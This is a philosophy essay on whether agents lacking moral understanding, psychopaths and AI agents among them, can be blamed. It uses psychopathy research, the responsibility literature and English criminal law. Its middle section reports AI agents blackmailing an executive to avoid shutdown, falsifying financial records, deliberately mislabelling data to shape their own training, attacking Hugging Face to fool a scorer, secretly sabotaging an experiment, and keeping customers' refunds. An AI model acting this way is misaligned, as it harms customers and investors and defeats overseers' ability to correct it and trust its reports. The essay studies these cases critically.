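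Aharoni and colleagues (2012) tried to remove prisoners' incentive to condemn everything in order to look reformed. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them that exactly half were wrong even without a rule against them, and asked which half. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, though those with higher scores on the emotional traits of psychopathy did somewhat worse. Intelligence did predict performance, explaining 54% of the variation by Levy's account. Dolan and Fullam (2010) had found that adolescent offenders high in psychopathy could say which rules were moral, but could not reliably use permission from authority as the test for this.

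Levy objects mainly that the 2012 study changed the question. Blair had asked what the patients themselves thought was wrong, while Aharoni and colleagues in effect asked which acts most people would call wrong. An anthropologist can answer that second question about a culture whose morality she rejects. The study also made the task easier by telling the prisoners how many acts belonged in each group. Finlay similarly thinks that psychopaths defer to other people when they make moral judgements, since the rules they cite do not seem to affect their own decisions. He disagrees that psychopaths understand other people's emotions and merely fail to share them. If they did understand those emotions, he argues, they could easily copy other people's judgements and would not make the errors that Blair reported.

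That argument relies on errors that researchers have since had trouble finding. Cima and colleagues (2010) found that psychopaths showed a normal pattern of judgements about dilemmas in which killing one person would save several others. Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong concluded from a 2013 review that psychopaths might have no specific deficit in moral judgement, despite their differences in emotion and conduct. A 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2 between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgement. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variation between people, which is too little to support a general inability to tell right from wrong.

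The emotional deficits are also less stable than the early studies suggested. Joseph Newman and colleagues found that psychopathic prisoners responded normally to threatening cues when the task directed their attention to those cues, but abnormally when they were concentrating on something else. On this account, a robber with psychopathy might overlook the fear in a cashier's face because he is concentrating on the till. But she may also be crying, with her hands up, and it is hard to believe that he misses all of it. A person can have a general capacity that fails in particular conditions, and we cannot tell from a diagnosis whether it failed during a particular crime.

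The evidence suggests that most people with psychopathy can apply moral norms, at least when they attend to them. It does not settle whether they accept any. Levy predicts that, if asked the right questions and given no reason to make a good impression, they would deny that some of these norms bind them. They may well deny it, but so might someone who could care about others and didn't. A more useful experiment would draw a man's attention to distress he had caused, then test whether he put it right when doing so cost him money and nobody would know. If he did, he had a capacity he had not been using. If he never did, inability would become more plausible, though settled indifference would produce much the same behaviour.

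### What AI agents write before they break a rule

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which might show whether an agent failed to understand a norm or disregarded it. In 2025, Anthropic examined such reasoning in tests that gave models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. When the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair, the model often threatened to expose him. Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then sent the message. An instruction not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail rarer but did not stop it, so ignorance of the rule cannot fully explain the behaviour. Anthropic has since reported much less misbehaviour in these tests.

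*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) compares different runs of the same simulation to see whether a model missed a harm or recognised it and continued. In one simulation, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of Marcus, who is closing down his start-up. Its job includes telling 11 investors how much money is left to share out. The files include a record of a $35,000 payment to Marcus and a lawyer's note telling him not to send out a figure until she has approved it. In one run, the model sent the notices and later, when Marcus asked, replaced the record of the payment with a harmless-looking entry, without ever writing that this was fraud.

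GPT-5.5 can evidently recognise this kind of fraud but often doesn't act on it, though that run alone might suggest it hadn't noticed. It refused to rewrite the board minutes to suggest that the board had approved the payment. In another run it refused to send the notices because they would understate what the investors were due, and in yet another it warned the investors without telling Marcus. Still, it altered company records in 13 of 20 runs. The attention studies of psychopathy show a similar pattern.

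A second experiment by Lynch and colleagues varied only the consequences of an act. Models had to label transcripts in which another AI had refused its operator's instructions, such as an instruction to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls when it read that the correct one would be used to train such refusals out of future models, and in 3.3% when it read that the opposite label would have that effect. Several Claude models behaved similarly, and some wrote that the refusals were right and should be preserved.

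This is closer to defiance than to indifference, since the models broke the norm of honest labelling for the sake of another norm. It was also partly covert, because Opus 4.8 still returned the wrong label in 16.7% of calls when it had an explicit option to decline.

### The agents that entered Hugging Face

A much larger set of records comes from a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI to study what the agents had written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had contacted each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete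 by permitted means. They mostly hoped to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and METR saw no case in which an agent decided that it was intended. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is hard to explain as ignorance or mistake, and it reads like the reasoning of someone who knows a rule and has found an excuse to break it.

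A few agents did act on ethical objections. One stayed out of the attack because it judged the activity malicious. Another used stolen credentials but held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the other agents for consent to email a researcher requesting access to data, and dropped the idea after one of them vetoed it as manipulating a real person. METR still concluded that ethical concerns very rarely limited what the agents did. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, it found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

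The agents were much better at following one another's rules. They placed holds on shared work, and one decided to respect a hold even though it could see many others breaking it. Another had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task. It tried to delay, then wrote that going ahead was the fairer choice and that it would honour the commitment. It would be odd to say that these agents had no understanding of promises, even if they followed these rules only because cooperation was useful.

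At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. In the cases that METR saw, their stated aim was always to trick the scorer, which they thought would read the transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents rarely wrote about hiding from humans. The tampering is therefore good evidence that they expected a penalty, but not of whether they thought cheating was wrong. The veto of the email is better evidence of understanding, because the objection concerned unwanted contact with a person rather than the score.

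These findings should be treated with some caution because METR had to use AI systems to read most of the material, and its check on whether agents knew they were out of bounds covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had partly faked. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single research model, so the 700 attackers are not independent pieces of evidence.

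### Selling snacks for profit

Some commercial simulations more closely resemble the refund case. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models run a simulated vending machine business for a year and tells them to finish with as much money as possible. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 at $5,478 and ChatGPT 5.2 at $3,591. Claude agreed to refund a customer but then kept the money, reasoning that every dollar mattered.

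*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a post by Andon Labs, describes deceptive business practices by Opus 4.6 and two later Claude models. One of the later models, Opus 4.7, received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items and paid none. GPT-5.5 had the same instructions and refunded everyone, yet it made more money when the two competed. The instruction to make money therefore cannot fully explain why Opus 4.7 paid no refunds.

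Later models seem to have known at least some of the relevant law. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could break the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements, such as minimum prices. Another Andon Labs post, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, says that Claude Fable 5 would lie and collude but would not commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect an act rather than how much harm it does.

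If that is right, Fable 5 behaves like the calculator in the fine example. But the model may just have learned to refuse insurance fraud more firmly because it is a more familiar crime than quiet price coordination.

### Why recorded reasoning can mislead

The reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that drove its behaviour. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed language models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models began to favour (A) on new questions but almost never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. A model's written reasoning therefore may not show whether a norm influenced its behaviour, even when it discusses ethics at length or never mentions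 the norm.

The labelling experiment contains a possible example. When the researchers removed the sentence about how the labels would be used, Claude Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label in 27.8% of calls. In the cases the researchers inspected, the models' reasoning mostly relied on loopholes, for instance that an AI which refuses a harmful order is complying with a higher order. The models may have believed this, or may have been justifying a preference they did not mention.

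Language models also learn from human writing, in which people about to do something wrong often say that it is wrong. A model might write such a remark because it fits this pattern. Training can further distort a model's written reasoning, since a model rewarded for reasoning that looks respectable learns to produce it. OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning, and METR thinks this may be why the agents seemed so unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning.

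Another difficulty is that a model may not believe the situation is real. In 11 of 20 runs in a simulated AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment that it objected to. It wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. A model that thinks the victims are fictional may not be disregarding anyone, but Gemini sabotaged the experiment nearly as often when it voiced no such suspicion (4 of 8 runs, compared with 7 of 12).

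The records still have some value, but they are more convincing when an experiment supports them. Opus 4.8's labels changed when their consequences changed, so the claim that it cared about those consequences does not depend on trusting what it wrote.

### Classifying the five agents

In the refund case, the manager is the easiest to classify because he is plainly indifferent. If he had told his staff never to show him complaints, he would instead be avoiding the knowledge, which would still be disregard.

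The five-year-old probably understands some norms, given what three-year-olds can do. She may think the coin became hers when the customer handed it over, or she may want it too much to let go. Her father could find out by explaining that the customer needs it back. If she then hands it over, she was mistaken about whose it was. If she agrees that it belongs to the customer but keeps her fist closed, she is showing weakness of will.

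The shopkeeper with severe psychopathy is the hardest case. He charms customers who complain, which suggests that he knows what they expect of him, so ignorance and mistake are unlikely. The remaining explanations are indifference and an inability to treat their losses as reasons, and we cannot tell which is correct from the experiments so far. Even if he has this inability, it may not exempt him from blame.

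The company does not fit into a single row of the table. Its complaints team doesn't know that the finance team is holding back payments, and the finance team doesn't know what customers have heard. But if the directors receive a report that the company promised 400 refunds last month and paid 12, and they ask no questions, the company has moved from ignorance to avoidance.

The program cannot understand the norm, because it treats a customer's claim only as a possible cost. The same would not be true of a language model doing the same job. Opus 4.6 could surely have explained why it owed its customer the money, and GPT-5.5 paid its customers while pursuing the same goal. If Opus 4.6's recorded reasoning is even roughly accurate, it knew about the refund and decided that the money mattered more, which makes it more like the manager than the program.

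## Whether an agent without moral understanding can be blamed

Suppose the shopkeeper with severe psychopathy cannot see a customer's claim as a reason to pay her. Many philosophers think it would then be wrong to blame him for keeping her money. Others think that someone to whom other people don't matter at all deserves blame more clearly than almost anyone. Baxter, in *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, says that he and others he has asked have trouble identifying their intuitions about such people.

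### The exempting argument

The case for exempting the shopkeeper is short:

1. It is fair to blame an agent for an act only if the agent could have recognised the moral reasons against it and responded to them.
2. Some agents could not have done this.
3. Therefore it is not fair to blame those agents.

Baxter defends a narrower version. He argues that psychopaths cannot see anyone but themselves as a source of value, so they cannot recognise reasons that come from other people's interests, needs and concerns. He concludes only that they are not responsible for failing to act on those reasons, so they might still be responsible for ignoring other reasons.

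Baxter compares psychopaths with a man who attacks a stranger during a paranoid delusion, believing that the stranger is a hostile alien. Few people would hold this man fully responsible, because he cannot respond to the reason not to attack, which is that the stranger is innocent. Psychopaths know whom they are hurting, but they do not recognize that the hurt counts against the act. Baxter accepts that a lack of concern does not excuse anyone by itself, so his argument applies only to agents who could not have been concerned.

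### JoJo, the dictator's son

The best-known example of an agent without moral understanding is JoJo, from Susan Wolf's 1987 paper on sanity and responsibility. JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. He spends his childhood at his father's side and grows up to share his values. As an adult he has people imprisoned, tortured or killed on a whim, and nobody forces him to. When he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he answers yes.

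Wolf was arguing against the theory that people are responsible for whatever expresses their "deep self", meaning roughly the desires and values they endorse on reflection. JoJo's cruelty fully expresses his deep self, yet Wolf doubts that he is responsible, because it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently. Her objection is that his upbringing left him unable to tell right from wrong, not that he failed to create his own character, since nobody does that. She would add the ability to tell right from wrong, which she calls sanity, to the conditions for responsibility. She also thinks that some slaveholders, Nazis and male chauvinists were not fully responsible, because they could not help having the mistaken values their societies had given them.

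Many people do not share her verdict on JoJo. In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) gave students one of three stories, with thirty students reading each, and asked them to rate JoJo's blameworthiness from 1 to 7. When the story did not mention his childhood, JoJo's average score was 5.8. In Wolf's version, which the researchers set in a country cut off from the outside world, his average was 4.77, and no student thought him entirely blameless. In the last story, JoJo spends a year abroad at 21 and sees that other rulers value their subjects' lives. The researchers expected this to make him seem more blameworthy, but his average was 4.93, not significantly different from the score for Wolf's version.

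The survey counts against Wolf's claim that JoJo is obviously not responsible, but it does not test the exempting argument, because none of the stories says that JoJo was unable to see that torture is wrong. Students to whom Faraci and Shoemaker had taught the case found such an inability very hard to believe. Faraci and Shoemaker themselves distinguish not knowing something from being unable to know it. They suggest that people blame JoJo because he should have worked out that torture is wrong, but blame him somewhat less because his upbringing made this difficult. If blame shrinks as the difficulty grows, it should disappear when the difficulty becomes an impossibility. Their explanation is therefore compatible with the exempting argument, though they are probably right that JoJo is a poor example of it.

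### Fair opportunities and intelligible demands

R. Jay Wallace argued in 1994 that we may hold someone morally responsible only if she can grasp moral reasons and control her behaviour in the light of them. On his account, holding someone responsible means making a demand of her and being ready to back it with blame or worse, which is unfair if she cannot understand the demand. It would be similarly unfair for a teacher to punish a deaf pupil for ignoring a shouted instruction. Brink's requirement that wrongdoers have had a fair opportunity to avoid the wrong rests on the same idea.

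A psychopathic shopkeeper who knows the rules does have an opportunity to follow them. He could pay his customers in order to stay out of court, just as the deaf pupil could copy her classmates. Levy notes that some writers therefore think understanding that an act is against the rules may be enough for responsibility. But when we blame the shopkeeper morally, we accuse him of giving his customers too little weight, as well as of breaking a rule. If he cannot see that they matter at all, he had no opportunity to give them more.

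Levy also sets out an argument that such a person would not deserve even ordinary blame for breaking conventions. Pushing into a queue is wrong partly because other people have planned around the queue and will be upset. Someone who cannot see why that matters misses most of what is wrong with pushing in. We could then blame him only as we blame people who break the rules of fashion.

Gary Watson supports the exempting argument in a different way. He sees blame as a demand addressed to the wrongdoer, and a demand makes sense only if its target can understand it as one. In his view, psychopaths lack the capacity for mutual recognition that this requires. The legal scholar Stephen Morse calls them "morally colour blind". A psychopath can learn that people get angry when he lies to them, but on this account he understands their anger only as a warning.

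However, people often blame those who will never listen. A torturer's victims may go on blaming him long after he is dead, and it would be strange to tell them that this makes no sense. Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert have described blame as a kind of protest, which can have a point even if its target never understands it. Watson could reply that such a protest may be addressed to bystanders, and that people can also lament a flood together without blaming it. But a flood expresses no attitude towards the people it drowns. If a psychopath's act does express one, his victims have something to protest against.

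Godman and Jefferson (2017), in *On Blaming and Punishing Psychopaths*, offer more practical reasons for holding psychopaths to account. Blaming them reaffirms the norms the rest of us care about. There is some evidence that people with psychopathic traits behave better when others keep holding them accountable, even without a moral change of heart. And we often cannot tell whether someone is a psychopath, so Godman and Jefferson think it better to err on the side of blame. These are sensible reasons for a practice of blaming, but they do not show that any particular psychopath deserves blame, since parents have much the same reasons for scolding a two-year-old.

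### The case for blaming the psychopath anyway

T. M. Scanlon, Smith and Talbert reject the first premise of the exempting argument. Scanlon argued in 1998 that someone who cannot see why injuring another person should count against his action still judges that it does not. On Scanlon's account, the victim objects to that judgement, and the person's inability to judge otherwise doesn't make it less objectionable. Smith holds that it makes sense to ask the person to justify the judgement because it reflects his assessment of reasons, and that moral responsibility requires nothing more.

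Talbert imagines a psychopath who feels like a beer and takes this as a reason to rob a shop. He cannot form a judgement with moral content, such as "the cashier's moral standing is not a good enough reason to stop", but he can judge that the cashier's pain is no reason to stop. Talbert thinks that acting on this judgement is already disrespectful enough to justify resentment.

Talbert then asks us to compare two people who injure you to get something they want. Both know that the act will hurt you, and neither considers whether it is justified. The first could have seen that it was wrong if she had thought about it, while the second is a psychopath and could not have. Their motives, knowledge and actions are the same. Talbert asks why only the first should be a proper target of resentment, when the difference between them is an ability she did not use.

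Talbert also considers when resentment is fitting. Fear represents something as dangerous, and it is fitting when the thing is dangerous. If resentment represents someone only as having deliberately treated me in a way I did not deserve, without justification, then it fits a psychopath. It does not fit him if it also represents him as able to recognise the moral reasons against doing so. In that case, Talbert says, a closely related emotion would fit, and having it would feel very much like blaming him. This fallback concedes a lot, because two emotions can feel alike and still differ in what they entitle us to, and the fairness argument was about whether we may demand remorse or impose a punishment.

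Pamela Hieronymi replied more directly to the fairness argument in 2004. She argued that the force of blame lies mostly in the judgement that someone has shown ill will or disregard, and that such a judgement cannot be unfair just because it is unpleasant to receive. If a landlord sees his tenants only as a source of cash, it is not unfair to believe this about him, even if he has never been able to see them any other way. It may still be unfair to punish him for it. So Wallace's argument works much better as a limit on what we do to wrongdoers than on what we think of them.

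### Disrespect and the mere lack of respect

Dana Nelkin answered Scanlon's side in 2015 by denying that the psychopath's act expresses ill will. She accepts that he fails to respect other people, but says that this is very different from disrespecting them.

Nelkin uses Watson's example of a simple creature called Psychlops. It can judge that something's flavour is a reason to eat it and that a step towards eating it is worth taking, but very little else. If Psychlops ate a person, its behaviour would in a sense imply the judgement that the person's death does not matter. Yet Watson says it is too simple to be malicious and is merely ferocious. According to Nelkin, a psychopath may be no more capable of ill will than Psychlops, because he is just as unable to see other people's interests as reasons. She argues that being indifferent to something requires being able to grasp it.

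Watson does not draw this conclusion himself. He points out that psychopaths live among us as colleagues, competitors and relatives. They can reflect on the pain they cause and endorse it, and they can oppose someone's aims just because they are hers. Talbert agrees that these abilities make the difference. A psychopath weighs many kinds of reasons, as other people do, so it is significant when he gives my welfare no weight.

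Nelkin also argues from a symmetry between cruelty and kindness. She imagines a man with no moral understanding who likes beer, cigarettes, car chases and the sight of other people enjoying themselves. He may even prefer to be the one who makes them happy. She thinks he isn't kind, because a kind person acts for someone else's sake. If enjoying people's happiness is not enough for kindness, enjoying their pain should not be enough for cruelty.

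Talbert replies that the example is unfairly seedy, and instead imagines a man who loves opera and poetry and likes giving other people a good glass of wine and an enjoyable evening. We might well feel something like gratitude to him. We thank a stranger who helps us even if we believe him when he says it was a pleasure. But the symmetry seems the weaker point, because Nelkin concedes she is not sure what in cruelty would correspond to acting for someone's sake. A boy who pulls the legs off spiders for fun seems cruel, whether or not he can think about the moral standing of spiders.

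Talbert's most damaging objection concerns ordinary wrongdoers rather than psychopaths. Nelkin describes the indifferent wrongdoer as someone who is aware of a moral claim and still does not care, but many ordinary wrongdoers are not aware of the claim at the time. A trader who never thinks about her customers has the capacity to see that she is wronging them but does not use it. If serious blame requires awareness, she escapes it, as do the psychopath and almost everyone else who does wrong unknowingly. If the capacity alone is enough, Nelkin has to explain how an unused capacity changes the attitude that the trader's act expresses.

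It is hard to see what that explanation could be. But Wallace and Brink do not need one. They think the trader's capacity matters because it gave her a chance to do better, whatever her act expresses. The exempting argument is therefore stronger when it rests on fairness than when it rests on the absence of ill will.

### Bears, and aliens who care about grass

Neither side thinks we should blame a bear for mauling a hiker. Wallace can say that the bear is blameless because it cannot grasp moral reasons. Scanlon can say that the bear does not judge which considerations are reasons, so its attack does not express a judgement that the hiker does not matter.

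Animals that plan well and live in complicated groups are harder for Scanlon's side to explain. A chimpanzee may wait until the dominant male is out of sight before attacking a rival. If breadth of reasoning separates the psychopath from Psychlops, it should also separate the chimpanzee from Psychlops, at least to some degree. Talbert's best answer is probably to appeal to the capacity to reflect on one's reasons and endorse them, which chimpanzees seem to lack or have only in a very limited form. Defenders of the exempting argument can explain the case more simply, since chimpanzees do not grasp moral claims as such.

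David Shoemaker imagines aliens who come to live among us and think it wrong to walk on a lawn because of what this does to the grass. Humans cannot see why that should matter morally, however often the aliens explain it. A man takes a short cut across a lawn. He is a rational adult who regularly weighs reasons, and he knows that he is flattening the grass but gives this no weight. If that is enough to express disrespect, the aliens would be justified in resenting him. Yet it seems wrong to say that he has shown the grass contempt.

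Talbert (2012) replied to Shoemaker on this comparison in *Accountability, Aliens, and Psychopaths*. One possible answer for someone who would blame psychopaths is to accept that, if grass really does have moral claims, the aliens are right to object to the man's attitude. On this view, we find their objection absurd only because we don't believe that grass has any claims. This answer is consistent, but it implies that we might all deserve resentment for faults we have no way to discover.

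The other answer is that people, unlike grass, can tell the psychopath that he is hurting them and beg him to stop. He also knows what it is to be hurt, and he usually objects when it happens to him. This difference is real, but it also makes it more likely that he could have recognised his victims' claims. Godman and Jefferson use a similar point to argue that psychopaths may understand more than their defenders suppose, since someone who resents harm to himself should be able to understand that others can be harmed in the same way. If so, psychopaths have at least some of the capacity that, on the exempting argument, blame requires, and we can blame them without relying on Scanlon's theory.

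### Contempt for a claim one cannot perceive

The two sides disagree most sharply over whether an agent can show contempt for a claim it could never perceive. Levy thinks it can, but only to a very limited extent. Following the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, he grades actions by their moral content. An act has the most moral content when the agent responds to moral reasons, less when the agent is aware of them but disregards them, and the least when the agent does not register them at all.

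Levy imagines a psychopath in a slave-owning society who does not bother to help hunt down an escaped slave. His neighbours think he has broken a moral rule, but he has done nothing wrong. He hasn't taken a stand against slavery either, because to him the rule about slaves was just one more thing that other people cared about. Levy points out that the man sees genuine moral rules the same way when he breaks them. Levy concludes that such people deserve much less blame than ordinary offenders, and that some may deserve none.

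Levy's second argument draws on evidence that some psychopaths have trouble imagining their own past and future. He argues that killing a person is especially bad because it destroys her plans and projects. Someone stuck in the present may not understand what it is to have such plans, so he cannot intend that particular harm. Levy quotes a psychopath who felt no worse about the people he had hurt than about squashing a bug. Godman and Jefferson object that these offenders may know what they are taking from their victims and not care. Levy accepts that the argument may not apply to psychopaths who plan successfully, so it would do little to excuse a man who has kept a shop running.

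The slave example does seem to show that a psychopath is not rejecting morality when he breaks its rules, but his victims may have another complaint. If the person who robs me understands my claim to my property and scorns it, I can complain that he rejected it. If he is instead a psychopath, I can still complain that I count for nothing with him, and this can be true whether or not he could have seen things differently. An agent needs some grasp of a claim to hold it in contempt, but he treats a person as if she does not matter if he is aware of her and of what he is doing to her, and gives that no weight when he decides what to do.

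This partly explains the lawn example. The man who walks on the grass has no contempt for its claims, but he treats it as if it does not matter. We think he is right to treat grass this way, but that a psychopath is wrong to treat his victims this way. Whether this is enough to blame the psychopath depends on what blame includes.

### Shoemaker's middle course

Watson and Shoemaker both allow that an act may be attributable to someone who is not accountable for it. Watson calls psychopaths cruel as well as dangerous, but does not think we can intelligibly hold them to moral demands. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong takes the same position. He says their actions clearly reflect lasting vices of character, but concludes from tests of their automatic responses to words such as "murder" that they can state moral rules without appreciating them. He therefore considers them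 unfit targets of resentment or punishment.

Finlay suggests a related view, on which someone is morally responsible for a wrong if he did it intentionally, knew the facts that made it wrong, and had no false beliefs that would excuse him. Blaming him then means judging that the act came from a bad character, one that is unmoved by certain reasons. A psychopath might have an excuse if he failed to notice that his victim was frightened, but not if he noticed and was indifferent, because excusing indifference would make it too easy to escape blame. Finlay adds that punishing people for what they never had the power to avoid may be unjust, but that thinking badly of them is not unjust in the same way.

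This middle course takes the most convincing claim from each side. Talbert seems right that the psychopath's act shows something objectionable about how he regards other people, and Wallace that it is unfair to make someone suffer for failing to meet a demand he could not understand.

It also has critics on both sides. Smith and Talbert think an act's cruelty is enough to justify resentment. Nelkin denies that psychopaths can be cruel. Shoemaker (2018), in *Cruel Jokes and Normative Competence*, argues that even moral criticism requires the ability to grasp moral norms. He bases this on people whose psychological impairments affect how they respond to cruel jokes and teasing, and who therefore seem less open to criticism for their responses.

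Shoemaker's distinction between two kinds of anger helps show what the middle course permits. People who are angry with a computer want to get rid of an obstacle, while people who are angry with a friend want to communicate something to her and sometimes to retaliate. The customers of a psychopathic shopkeeper can reasonably feel the first kind of anger. They can also think him callous, warn their friends about him and insist on a refund. On this view, they cannot fairly demand that he feel guilty, or want him to suffer until he does.

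### Whether such agents exist

The dispute assumes that someone could reason as well as the rest of us but be unable to grasp moral reasons. Litton (2008), in *Responsibility status of the psychopath*, doubts that anyone like this exists. He suggests that the capacity to govern oneself rationally includes the capacity to understand moral considerations and act on them. If so, a person who cannot grasp moral reasons will have wider problems with reasoning. Both sides could then agree to excuse such a person to some extent, because both require a general capacity to reason for responsibility.

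There is some evidence that people with psychopathy are also careless about their own futures. Levy mentions a prisoner with psychopathy who said he intended to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, although he was not qualified for any of these jobs. Finlay suggests that caring about other people and caring about one's own future may both depend on vividly imagining how someone would feel in circumstances that are not present. If so, a person who lacks this ability will treat his future self almost as carelessly as he treats everyone else.

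But some people with psychopathic traits do very well in business, and they best fit the philosophers' description. Litton would have to say either that they have hidden problems with reasoning or that they can grasp moral reasons after all. Both may be true of many of them. Even so, if people who are blind to morality tend to plan badly, it does not follow that no one could be morally blind and have good judgement. The refund program is not a counterexample to Litton's view. It is good at staying solvent, but it cannot evaluate whether staying solvent is worth doing, so it does not govern itself in the sense that interests Litton.

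In *Moral responsibility in psychopathy*, Ramplin and Ayob contrast an exempting view, on which psychopaths cannot function as moral agents, with a mitigating view, on which they are only impaired. Psychopathy is a matter of degree, so the mitigating view is more likely to be true of most people with the diagnosis. They would then deserve some blame, but less than someone who easily recognises what he owes to others.

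### Ignorance that comes from an earlier fault

Someone who does not know that an act is wrong may still be to blame for it if the ignorance is their own fault. The philosopher Holly Smith gave the example of a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He didn't know this was dangerous, but only because he had neglected to read a recent article in a medical journal. If we blame him for the baby's blindness, we do so because of this earlier failure.

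Moral ignorance can have the same kind of history. A manager who avoids anyone likely to criticise him may end up sincerely believing that his business is honest, but the belief does not excuse him. Faraci and Shoemaker point out that JoJo's ignorance is more fundamental. Most people who give offence without realising it want to show goodwill but misjudge how to do so. JoJo knows that he is expressing ill will to his subjects but does not know that this is wrong. He may still have had chances to find out, for instance when he watched the people he had ordered his men to torture.

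An agent that never had the capacity to recognise moral reasons has no such earlier fault. It could never have taken more care to learn what it owed to others, because it could not have seen why that was worth learning. By contrast, a man who kept taking a drug that he knew was destroying his concern for other people would be to blame for losing a capacity he once had. Baxter's psychopath acquired his condition through his genes, a traumatic childhood or both, and the refund program's designer built it without the capacity.

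### Who is to blame for the missing refunds

The disagreement affects only some of the agents who kept money they had promised to return. The table shows the verdicts on four of them, assuming the shopkeeper really cannot grasp his customers' claims. For a company, there is also the question of whether it can have attitudes of its own.

| Agent | Exempting argument | Scanlon, Smith and Talbert | Middle course |
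|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | To blame, because he could have responded to the customers' claims | To blame, because he counts those claims for nothing | His conduct is attributable to him, and he is accountable for it |
| Five-year-old | A little to blame at most, as her capacity is still developing | A little to blame at most, as her judgements about reasons are not yet settled | Her choice may show what she wanted, but others can demand little of her |
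| Shopkeeper | Not to blame | To blame | His conduct shows that he is callous, but he is not accountable for it |
| Program | Not to blame | Not to blame, because it is too much like Psychlops | Its conduct is attributable to it only in a thin sense, and it is not accountable |

The three positions clearly disagree only about the shopkeeper, and even on the first position he may not be wholly exempt from blame. Levy allows that psychopaths might grasp some moral norms that do not depend on other people's distress, and keeping one's word could be one of them. If the shopkeeper thinks that promises must be kept, at least when they are made to him, he may deserve blame for breaking his own promise even though he cannot see why his customers' disappointment matters.

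Even people who would blame the shopkeeper have little reason to blame the program. Talbert's case for blaming psychopaths relies on what they share with other people, including the wide range of things they treat as reasons and their ability to endorse their own actions. The program compares expected balances. It does not judge that its customers are unimportant, just as a chess program does not judge that its opponent's feelings are unimportant.

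A language model in the same job is harder to assess. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 kept a customer's money after apparently weighing the refund against its profits. On the exempting argument, whether it can be blamed depends on whether it could have treated the customer's claim as a reason to pay, and another model's having paid its customers does not show that Opus 4.6 could. On Scanlon's side, the question is whether Opus 4.6 makes judgements about reasons or only writes as people do when they make them. Its written reasoning is not reliable enough to settle either question.

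## What the criminal law requires an offender to understand

A criminal court would very probably convict the shopkeeper with severe psychopathy, whatever philosophers conclude about him. In England the obvious charge is fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that he promised refunds he did not intend to pay, that he meant to gain by it, and that he was dishonest, but not that he could understand why his customers' losses mattered.

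For 35 years, the English test for dishonesty required an offender to have some understanding of moral standards. From 1982, a jury had to ask whether the defendant realised that ordinary decent people would call his conduct dishonest. The UK Supreme Court rejected that question in *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), and the criminal courts followed. A jury now works out what the defendant knew or believed about the facts, then judges his conduct by ordinary standards of honesty, whether or not he recognises them. One of the court's reasons was that the old question made a conviction less likely the more warped the defendant's own standards were.

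### Ignorance of the law

Mens rea normally concerns the act, its circumstances and its results. A man who doesn't know there is a knife in his bag has not knowingly carried one. If he knows about the knife but has never heard that carrying it is a crime, his ignorance of the law is no defence. *M’Naghten Rules*, a summary by the barristers at Exchange Chambers, includes the old presumption that every man knows the law of the land.

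Nobody knows all of the law, and courts have applied the presumption that everyone does even to people who could not have known it. In 1800, English judges upheld the conviction of a ship's captain under a statute that Parliament had passed while he was at sea, before the news could reach him, though they recommended a pardon. The usual defence of the rule is practical. If ignorance were an excuse, traders would have a reason not to open letters from the consumer protection office. A second reason is that people usually know that serious crimes are wrong without reading a statute. But this reason is weak for technical offences, and it does not apply to someone who cannot tell what is wrong.

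Ignorance of the law is usually no defence, but there are exceptions, mostly for crimes whose definitions refer to the law. In 1974, the English Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a tenant who had torn out panels he had installed in his flat. The panels legally belonged to his landlord, but he thought they were his, so he had not meant to damage another person's property. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a pilot had not "willfully" evaded income tax if he sincerely believed he owed none, however unreasonable the belief. His view that the tax was unconstitutional was no defence. These exceptions therefore protect people who misunderstand their legal position, but not those who understand it and see nothing wrong with what they are doing.

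### M'Naghten and the meaning of "wrong"

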